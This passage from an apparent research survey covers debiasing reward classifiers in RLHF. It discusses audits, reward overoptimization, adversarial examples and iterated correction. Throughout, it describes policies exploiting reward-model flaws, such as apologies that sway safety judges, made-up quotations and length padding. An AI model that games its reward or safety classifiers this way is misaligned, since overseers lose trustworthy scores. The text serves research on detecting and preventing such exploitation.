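Real preference datasets differ enough for this to matter. Lamparth and colleagues cite Findeis and colleagues (2025), who tested how well a rule of preferring neutral answers to informative ones reproduced human labels. The rule matched 58.0% of the relevant labels in one dataset and 40.8% in another, so a developer would find a bias toward neutral answers in the first and toward informative answers in the second.

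### Four starting policies with the same audit results

Even an audit with more features, more prompts and the exact true reward of every answer would not be enough. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from the audit answers' scores, features and true rewards can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection for every starting policy.

The proof is a single example. The score is $r=q+l+k$, where $q$ is quality, $l$ is length and $k$ is stated confidence, and true reward is $q$ alone. In the audit data, all three are independent standard normal variables. The correction removes $l$ from the score, and every audit result looks good:

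- The weight on length falls from 1 to 0.
- The correlation between score and true reward rises from 0.58 to 0.71.
- The share of pairs ranked correctly rises from 70% to 75%.

Now optimize four starting policies against the score before and after the correction. Their answers differ from one another only in how the features correlate. As in the earlier Gaussian example, the optimum moves each average according to these correlations, so removing length changes average confidence by $-\mathrm{corr}(l,k)/\beta$ and true reward by $-\mathrm{corr}(l,q)/\beta$. With $\beta=1$:

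| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.50 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.50 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | Overcorrection |

The audit results are the same in all four rows because the audit data, the classifier and the correction are the same.

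The published proof uses +0.5 for length and confidence, where the table uses −0.5. The negative sign matches the idea that hedging adds words, and it makes the result more robust. With +0.5, policy C loses true reward only if $\beta$ stays the same. At equal KL divergence, its gain in true reward rises from 1.25 to 1.50, so the correction helps. With −0.5, the gain falls from 1.25 to 1.12 even at equal divergence.

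The theorem needs few assumptions. Scores and features must be bounded, so the proof cuts the normal distributions off at some large value. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed. The example uses normal distributions and a linear score only to make the calculation easy.

However, the theorem shows only that good audit results are compatible with a loss of true reward, not how often the two occur together. It also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can estimate what the optimized policy would do by weighting each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, normalized for each prompt. This works under light optimization pressure. At 10 nats, the optimized policy's typical answers are roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely under that policy as under the starting one, so a few hundred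 samples per prompt will rarely include any of them.

### Low average error

A related result concerns the classifier's error rather than its bias. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. As Lamparth and colleagues summarize it, a low expected error in the reward model does not in general guarantee low regret, and adding a KL penalty does not provide that guarantee when the optimized policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

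Suppose a classifier gives every answer the same correct score, except for one harmful answer in a million, which it scores 20 points too high. The average error over the starting policy's answers is 0.00002 points, and an audit of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of missing the flaw. With $\beta=1$, optimization multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{20}$, so it makes up 99.8% of the optimized policy's answers. A test with lighter optimization, such as best-of-64, would almost always miss the flaw too.

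### What preferences leave undetermined

A classifier that used only the features that make answers good would judge any policy's answers correctly, so the choice of audit data wouldn't matter. But preference data alone don't reveal which features those are. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with an annotator who always sees a large red box and a small blue one and always prefers the large red one, so the preferences don't show whether the annotator cares about size or color.

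Let a box's score be $a$ points for being large plus $b$ points for being red. Comparisons between large red boxes and small blue ones depend only on $a+b$, so $(a,b)=(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(5,-3)$ fit equally well, however many of these comparisons the developer collects. All three scores also rank every pair correctly in an audit that uses the same boxes. A policy that can also make large blue or small red boxes would respond to each score differently. With $(5,-3)$, it would make large blue ones.

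In real data, the longer answer doesn't always win. If it wins in 80% of pairs, a classifier can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The pairs where the shorter answer wins would be enough to separate length from quality if the data also measured quality directly, but the classifier has to infer quality from the same text that determines length. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary reward model training cannot always distinguish an artifact that affects the label from one that is only correlated with something that does.

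Preference data also don't determine how a policy should treat answers that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. Annotators compared only the first two, and each got one vote. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy that gives those two answers equal probability, including one that gives the third answer a probability of 90%. In their toy experiment with a single preference pair, DPO and two similar methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

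More information can resolve the ambiguity. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* asks annotators for their reasons and uses them to identify the relevant feature, and this significantly reduced reliance on the wrong ones. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends designing comparisons to vary features in a controlled way, instead of collecting whatever users and models write. Its experiments assumed that the researchers knew each user's objectives, which developers usually don't know. Cross-prompt augmentation also depends on outside information, namely the rule that an answer written for another prompt should lose.

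### How well benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality

These results do not rule out that audits are useful in practice, and several studies have measured how useful they are. In the most systematic, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. They optimized a policy against each and used the other reward models in turn as the gold standard. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy quality of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Adding more answers per prompt to the test raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Wen and colleagues also found that the correlation can weaken when the reward model and the policy are tested on different prompts.

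Adding label noise is a fairly easy case because it makes a reward model worse everywhere, but a debiased classifier and the original may differ by only a point of accuracy and fail on different answers.

Other results on how well benchmark scores predict downstream performance vary widely. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found that its benchmark strongly predicted best-of-n performance. In reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, the best of three benchmarks had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. The published values are consistent with a ranking of just six reward models, in which case even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

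Individual comparisons show how far apart accuracy and policy quality can be:

- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy against two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.
- Ivison and colleagues (2024), whose results Lamparth and colleagues report, ran PPO with four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. The policies' averages were within 1.2 points of each other and came from single runs, so the order may not be reliable.
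- Shen and colleagues (2023), also cited there, changed a reward model's training in a way that moved its accuracy by at most one point. Human raters nevertheless found the resulting policy more useful (57.8% against 50.9%).

InfoRM fits the same pattern, since its policy collapsed in mathematics even though its ranking accuracy was ordinary. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the policy's win rate among models of the same size.

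Part of the explanation is that benchmarks test reward models on answers that don't come from the policy being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on such answers can mislead, because during training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers. Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, though *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless or even help training. Its measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually predicted policy quality better, but the correlation could still be weak.

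An average can also hide the bias a developer is looking for. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, the top-ranked reward model had an average accuracy of 70.1%. Lamparth and colleagues note that its accuracy was 89.0% on pairs where style favored the better answer, but 46.6%, below chance, where style favored the worse one. A breakdown like this is useful, but it still covers only a fixed set of answers.

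Benchmark accuracy can rule out poor reward models, but it is too coarse to confirm that a correction that changes accuracy by a point or two has improved the policy.

### What measuring the optimized policies can establish

Alongside their negative theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that an evaluator can always assign the right category if they know the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature for the policies optimized before and after the correction. This result nearly restates the definitions, since those averages define the categories. The conditions are difficult to meet because the evaluator needs a trustworthy measure of true reward and a complete list of spurious features. With finite samples, the evaluator also has to treat changes within sampling error as no change.

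A test that finds no bias covers only the features on its list, and no real list is complete. If Lamparth and colleagues had tracked only multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy in their GRPO experiment, they would have concluded that the length penalty did nothing but shorten the answers. The reward model in that experiment also has biases that few people would think to list. An audit by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested 17 candidate attributes and found 10 that the reward model favored but a strong language model judge disfavored. Those 10 included triple spaces between words and made-up quotations attributed to named officials.

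Averages can also miss changes that cancel out, such as overconfidence on some topics and underconfidence on others.

None of the 30 methods in Lamparth and colleagues' survey had all the evidence the positive theorem requires. Of the twelve that reported a gain in true reward without a failure elsewhere, three tracked the length of the policy's answers, and only CROME tracked something other than length, which was refusals. The survey's standard is strict, and a method that didn't meet it may still have worked.

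For three of the five methods reported to lose true reward, the evidence comes from published experiments. Two of the three balanced the training data by length. Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that balancing cut a reward model's accuracy on one dataset from 61.5% to 52.6%. On two other datasets, the resulting policies won 44% and 57% of comparisons with ordinary ones. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that a judge preferred the policy trained with balanced data in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 45%. The balanced policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before any reinforcement learning, which suggests overcorrection. The third method, the length-corrected form of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues also tested, lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45% at one KL setting.

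### A test protocol

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside true reward. Their definitions use a single KL coefficient, but since true reward can peak and then decline, a test should cover several levels of pressure. A full protocol could look like this:

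1. Choose two starting policies from different model families. Fit the correction on two sets of audit data with different annotators, and check whether the outcome changes.
2. Sample 256 answers per prompt from each starting policy. Select the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 with the original classifier and again with the corrected one. This covers about 0.6 to 4.5 nats without any training.
3. Train policies against both classifiers at three or more levels of KL divergence, going past the point where true reward peaks under the original classifier. Compare them at equal divergence, and report how the correction changed the spread of the scores.
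4. Measure true reward by a method that doesn't share the classifier's preferences, such as checking final answers in mathematics or asking experts what a safety-related answer reveals.
5. Measure length, stated confidence and sycophancy in every policy's answers, along with the targeted feature. For a safety classifier, add refusals and disclaimers.
6. If true reward falls, repeat the test with a half-strength correction. An improvement over the original classifier means that the full correction was too strong. If no partial strength helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

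Using two starting policies matters because results from one setup often don't hold in another. *ODIN* reported better policies from a single starting model. When Bu and colleagues implemented the method on other data, its policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. Unlike the original experiment, however, theirs did not compare the policies at equal length.

Refusals belong on the list because they have already appeared as a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* in which policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training. The researchers who ran it identified overcautious refusals as the remaining form of exploitation. They gave examples but did not compare the number of refusals with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

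Reinforcement learning takes most of the compute. Two starting policies, two classifiers, three levels of divergence and four random seeds require 48 training runs for one version of the correction, and four seeds may be too few. In the GRPO experiment, trivia accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.52 with the milder length penalty, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.57 was too wide to tell whether the drop was real. Best-of-$n$ needs much less compute, because one set of samples can be reused for every value of $n$ and both classifiers. A developer can use it first to reject bad corrections, then run reinforcement learning only on those that pass.

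## What adversarial attacks on classifiers show

For more than a decade, researchers have searched for errors in image classifiers by constructing adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with a small change chosen to make the classifier fail. Optimizing a policy against a reward classifier also searches for errors, but under different conditions, so the results for image classifiers apply only in part.

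### An attacker's search and a policy's search

Given an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the change that raises the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$ the most:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, usually those with a norm of at most $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. At $\varepsilon=8/255$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each pixel changes by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and people still see the same picture. The main defense is adversarial training, which runs this search at every training step and trains the classifier on the results.

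An attacker looks for the worst case for each input, whereas a policy is trained to maximize its average score minus a penalty for KL divergence. Image attacks usually also follow the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Training gives the policy only the scores of the answers it samples, so it can't learn to exploit a flaw that none of those answers reveals.

The attacker has to stay close to the original input, whereas a policy can write anything but incurs a larger KL penalty for making unlikely answers common. If a share $s$ of the starting policy's answers has a spurious feature, half of the answers have it at the KL-regularized optimum once the feature raises the score by $\beta\ln\frac{1-s}{s}$. At $\beta=0.2$, that takes a bonus of only 0.44 points for a disclaimer that appears in one answer in ten, but about 10 points for a meaningless string that appears in one in $10^{22}$.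 This is why the high-scoring token sequences in Kwa and colleagues' search would have been of little use to a policy.

A successful attack on a classifier doesn't prove that a policy optimized against it will find the same flaw. Resistance to small changes in an answer is also weak evidence that the classifier will withstand a policy that can rewrite the whole answer.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

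One might expect adversarial examples to exploit random defects in a classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many exploit real regularities in the data. They treat a feature as a function $f$ of the input, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

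$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two kinds, because both lower the loss.

To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a random target class for each picture, changed the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labeled "cat", so most labels look wrong to a person. A new classifier trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

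Some of that accuracy could come from visible features that the alterations had strengthened slightly. A second version of the experiment rules this out as the main explanation. It chose the target according to the original class, so that every dog picture, for example, had the target "cat". A classifier that relied on what people see would then be wrong on nearly every test picture, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the second. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

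This also explains why an attack on one classifier often works on others, because classifiers trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Among five network architectures, those that learned more from the relabeled pictures were more vulnerable to attacks designed for the original classifier.

If preference data contain patterns like these, a reward classifier can be exploitable even when nothing went wrong in training, and more data of the same kind will not help. Two reward classifiers trained on similar preferences would probably share the flaw, so their agreement is weak evidence of true reward. People may also be unable to perceive some of these patterns. A developer can list length and apologies but not a pattern nobody has noticed, so methods that need the feature specified in advance can't correct for it. Methods that don't need a list still have to deal with the fact that these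 patterns really do predict the labels.

### What ignoring fragile features costs

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case in which giving up non-robust features has to reduce accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One robust feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are each only weakly informative:

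$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, any one weak feature is almost useless, but the average of the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by $2\eta=0.06$ can shift the mean of that average to $-0.03y$, so that its sign is correct only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of $x_1$, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

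No classifier avoids the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if accuracy on unattacked inputs is at least $1-\delta$, accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The reason is that a positive input whose robust feature is correct looks, after the attack, exactly like an unattacked negative input whose robust feature is wrong. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so it can be right about only one. Robust features are correct 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time, a ratio of 19 to 1, so accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. (Inputs whose robust feature is wrong give a tighter limit.) A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate, at most 76%.

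So making a reward classifier more robust can slightly lower its accuracy on held-out pairs, and a small loss doesn't necessarily mean it was overcorrected. CROME's half-point loss on data like its training set may be an example. But the discarded features carried real information, and they are worth keeping when the optimization pressure is light. In the numerical example, the weak features remain more accurate than $x_1$ until the attacker can move each of them by about $0.45\eta$. Which classifier is better depends on how hard someone will optimize against it, as in the earlier examples where removing a spurious feature helped at one KL divergence and hurt at another.

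The trade-off also depends on how well the robust feature predicts the label. If $p$ rises to 0.99, a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 99% accurate in both conditions. A developer who can get better labels for what an answer reveals may therefore gain more than one who only removes stylistic features.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. Moving every weak feature by $2\eta$ makes them look exactly as they would under the other label, so the attack arguably changes the input's real class. The same question arises for policies. If a policy alters so many details of a harmful answer that the answer no longer explains how to do harm, the higher safety score is correct. Whether a change counts as exploitation therefore depends on a judgment, outside the mathematics, about which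 changes should leave the score alone.

### Attacks that exploit one model's quirks

Ilyas and colleagues noted that Nakkiran had constructed some adversarial examples that do not exploit a feature of the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They first repeated the relabeling experiments and got similar results, 62.0% and 33.4%.

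To classify an attack, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network, identical except for the random starting weights. If the altered picture also changes the copies' output, the attack probably altered something that all of them had learned from the data. If the copies' output barely changes, they call the example an adversarial bug, meaning a flaw specific to one set of weights. They measure the change as the distance between the copies' average outputs before and after the attack, divided by the typical distance between outputs for real pictures of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug, and a value of 1 means that the outputs before and after the attack are as far apart as those for real pictures of the two classes typically are.

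Two checks support this measure. Training on relabeled examples designed not to affect the copies gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing, so those examples contained almost nothing useful about the classes. They were also unstable, since applying the random crops, rotations and color changes used in training returned 86% of the pictures to their correct class, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks.

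The weakest attacks relied mostly on bugs. At $\varepsilon=1/255$, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at $3/255$ and 0.2% at $8/255$, where nearly all attacks used features of the data. Attacks that exploit bugs appear to need smaller changes, but when larger changes are allowed, gradients lead mainly to the predictive features.

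Crawford and colleagues also re-examined another experiment from the 2019 paper. Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained classifier uses, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. In the replication, that robustness did not withstand stronger attacks:

| Training | No attack | $\varepsilon=3/255$ | $\varepsilon=8/255$ |
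|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on the "robust" pictures | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for a robust model. Crawford and colleagues' own measurements point to another explanation. Most successful attacks on the third classifier still used predictive features, with less than 10% scoring below 0.10 at $8/255$. The classifier seems to have relearned fragile features from pictures meant to exclude them. They suggest that robust features are themselves composed of fragile ones, so a dataset cannot dictate how a network will compute the robust features.

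Data augmentation can leave a classifier exploitable even when the training pairs are correct. CROME's edited pairs, for instance, train a classifier to reward completeness, but the classifier might detect completeness by counting list items or headings. A policy could then exploit that shortcut.

### Robust training that increases reliance on spurious features

If spurious features caused all adversarial vulnerability, training against attacks should reduce a classifier's reliance on them. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it often does the opposite. They first analyzed linear regression with weights $\theta$, where the expected loss under attack is

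$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,\qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2=1-c_1^2.$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error, and $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the most that an attack can move the prediction. The $q$-norm is $\ell_2$ for $\ell_2$ attacks and $\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Adversarial training therefore allows some ordinary error in exchange for a smaller weight norm, and spreading weight over spurious features can reduce that norm.

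Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are always equal in the training data. Weights of $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ on the core and spurious features then give identical predictions. An $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can move the first prediction by $\varepsilon$ but the second by only $0.71\varepsilon$, so adversarial training favors using both features. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can move both predictions by $\varepsilon$, so training against it favors neither set of weights. If the spurious feature is instead always three times as large as the core feature, weights of $(0,\tfrac13)$ give the same predictions as $(1,0)$, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack can move them by only $\varepsilon/3$. Adversarial training then favors using the spurious feature alone.

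Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, ten trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy fell when the background was random instead of from the object's own class. It fell more than it did for ordinary classifiers in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models. One $\ell_2$ model lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the corresponding ordinary model. On Waterbirds, where land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, breaking that pattern reduced accuracy more than it did for ordinary classifiers in all of the $\ell_2$ models and 60% of the $\ell_\infty$ models.

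Adversarially trained classifiers are less accurate in general, but this doesn't fully explain their larger drops. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and surroundings, their accuracy fell by more than in proportion to their ordinary accuracy. On blurred or noisy pictures, which keep the usual backgrounds, the fall was only proportional.

Spurious features can protect a classifier from attack. When Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that color predicted the class, classifiers trained with a stronger color correlation were more accurate under attack. However, the test pictures had the same correlation, and the attacker could not simply change the tint. A policy optimized against a safety classifier has no such restriction. A long apology is hard to remove by changing a few characters, so it would count as a robust feature against an attacker limited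 to small edits, but a policy can add one to any answer. Training a safety classifier against small edits could therefore make it rely more on apologies. Adversarial training of reward models that searches for whole answers does not have this particular weakness.

The effect does not always occur. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. They trained it on clean data, altered the data to attack it, trained a second classifier on the altered data, and compared the two on test data without the spurious correlation. Changes limited by the $\ell_\infty$ norm improved accuracy when the training correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature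 separated the classes better, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes could reduce accuracy.

These results come from simulated data and very small changes ($\varepsilon=0.01$). If they extend to safety classifiers, the outlook is poor, because stock refusal phrases are probably easier to recognize than harmful content and correlate strongly with the label.

### Whether debiased classifiers resist attacks better

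The more relevant experiment for causal debiasing would remove spurious features without adversarial training, then attack the resulting classifier. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) is often cited on this question but does not run that experiment. Its causal graph divides the causes of a picture into content, which determines the label, and style, which does not. Style and content are independent in the graph, but they become correlated once the picture is given because both helped produce it. *CausalAdv* concludes that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they rely on the resulting correlation between style and label.

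Their training method, however, includes adversarial examples. It adds a second output that predicts the label from an estimate of the picture's style, for both original and attacked pictures. Without this causal term, one version of the method is ordinary adversarial training and the other is TRADES, a well-known variant. The comparison therefore shows what the term adds to training that is already adversarial. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$:

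| Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 51.9% |
| With the causal term | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 53.6% |
| With the causal term | 81.2% | 54.6% |

The gains are 2.5 and 0.9 points, which is small compared with the effect of adversarial training itself. Without adversarial training, Crawford and colleagues' ordinary classifier was 0.7% accurate at the same attack strength, although it used a different network. The causal term trains the classifier so that style predicts the label equally well with and without an attack, which means the classifier can still use style. *CausAdv* (2024), which proposes a method for detecting adversarial examples, likewise describes the approach as a variant of adversarial training that doesn't address the elimination of spurious correlations.

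Other positive results have similar complications. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024) reduced reliance on image backgrounds and lowered a measure of overfitting in robustness to 3.5 points, compared with 9.4 to 14.4 for an earlier method, but it also used adversarial training. For text classifiers, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) derives a training objective from a causal graph and shows that it aligns with randomized smoothing, an established defense that adds random noise to inputs. The noise may provide the protection even if the causal interpretation is wrong.

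*CausalDiff* (2024) relies more on causal modeling, using a generative model to separate the factors that cause the label from those that don't. In one experiment, accuracy stayed at 71.8% or higher as attack strength increased to 6.4, and an attacker needed considerably larger changes to the input to alter the prediction. This suggests that separating the factors can help, though the benefit may depend on having a generative model of the inputs, which debiased reward classifiers usually lack.

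The most direct evidence is negative. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, Zou and Liu (2023) examined methods meant to keep classifiers accurate when the data change, sometimes by learning invariant features. They found existing methods vulnerable to adversarial attacks and had to design new algorithms to improve robustness. Evidently, learning to be invariant to the changes represented in the training data does not protect a classifier from changes that an attacker selects.

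### Changes of wording alone

Some attacks on safety judges require no search. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's paired test, adding an apology swayed judges from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same direction. By the reasoning of Ilyas and colleagues, a change that transfers between models from different developers probably exploits a pattern their training data share, such as the link between apologies and refusals. The apology swayed Command R in the opposite direction, so the link does not affect every model in the same way.

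*Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) measured how well text classifiers withstand the replacement of one word and found that models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in robustness. Training on automatically generated examples of such changes reduced the success rate of single-word attacks by 30.4% for BERT and 21.2% for DistilBERT, averaged over four datasets. In most cases, it lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 1%. Classifiers can thus become more robust to a narrow set of edits with little loss of accuracy, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' model. But these classifiers were trained on the same kind of edit used to attack them, and a policy can change an answer's style in many other ways.

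### Learned correlations and regions without data

Causal debiasing is designed to correct errors that a classifier learns from correlations in its training data, such as passing a harmful answer because it contains an apology. It changes how the classifier uses features that varied in those data, but it provides no information about answers unlike any in them. A harmful answer that passes in an unusual mixture of languages may be of this kind, in which case no training label determined its score.

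Researchers who study distribution shift make a similar distinction between correlation shift, where familiar features relate to the label in a new way, and diversity shift, where new features appear. *On the Connection Between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin et al., 2023) cites evidence that methods which do well on one kind of shift tend to do poorly on the other. The paper's method, which applies a separate adversarial change to each source of data, improved results on both.

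Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization reduced errors from blind spots but did not make the learned features more robust. The method trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. At the weakest attack strength, it reduced the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change needed to alter the predictive features stayed at 0.013, on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 1, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Debiasing could plausibly do the reverse, making the learned features more robust while leaving the blind spots in place.

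The two errors can overlap. Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and examples that use features of the data probably form a continuous spectrum. One example of overlap is a reward classifier that extends a learned preference for length to answers longer than any in its data. This error occurs outside the data, but a learned correlation produces it, so debiasing for length can prevent it.

Developers could adapt the test with multiple copies to tell which kind of error a policy is exploiting. They would train several reward classifiers on the same preferences with different random seeds, optimize a policy against one, and score its answers with the others. If only the first classifier's score rises, the policy has probably found a quirk of that model, and removing a named feature is unlikely to help. If all the scores rise but true reward does not, the classifiers share an error, which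 may come from the preference data or from the pretrained model they all started from. Debiasing can help if developers can identify the feature behind a shared error. If the error occurs because no one has labeled answers like the ones the policy now writes, developers need to collect labels for them.

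## Correcting the classifier again as new exploits appear

Causal debiasing usually corrects a classifier once, for features that its developers named or modelled in advance. Developers can instead collect answers that the current classifier overrates, label them, retrain the classifier, optimize the policy against it and repeat. They need to be able to tell that an answer scored too high, but they don't need to know why. The new labels also cover the answers that optimization produces, including kinds that were missing from the original data.

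Lamparth and colleagues think repeated correction is unavoidable for rewards learned from preferences, because biases are often discovered only after training. Repeating the correction is worthwhile if each round leaves the policy less to exploit than the previous one did.

### Fresh labels in every round

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it with PPO.

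The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. With the first proxy, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative, but it stayed positive with the later ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every variant that Wolf and colleagues tried still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, as one would expect with four times as much data. But a proxy trained only on the latest round's labels also avoided the collapse, so part of the benefit comes from labelling the optimized policy's own answers rather than from having more labels.

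Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had become less varied, which left little for reinforcement learning to select from. A better classifier may therefore not help a policy that has already overoptimized.

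The remaining error was at high divergence, where the policy had gone well beyond the answers in the training data. The distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again there in every round. Each round seems to extend the range in which the proxy is reliable, but the policy can still leave that range.

The experiment also treats the labels as always correct, because the same gold model supplies them and measures success. Human annotators who overvalue apologies would keep doing so in every round.

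### Searching for overrated answers

An ordinary policy is an inefficient way to find exploits, since many of its high-scoring answers really are good. Bukharin and colleagues train a separate attacker in their method, Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$, and gives the attacker the reward

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

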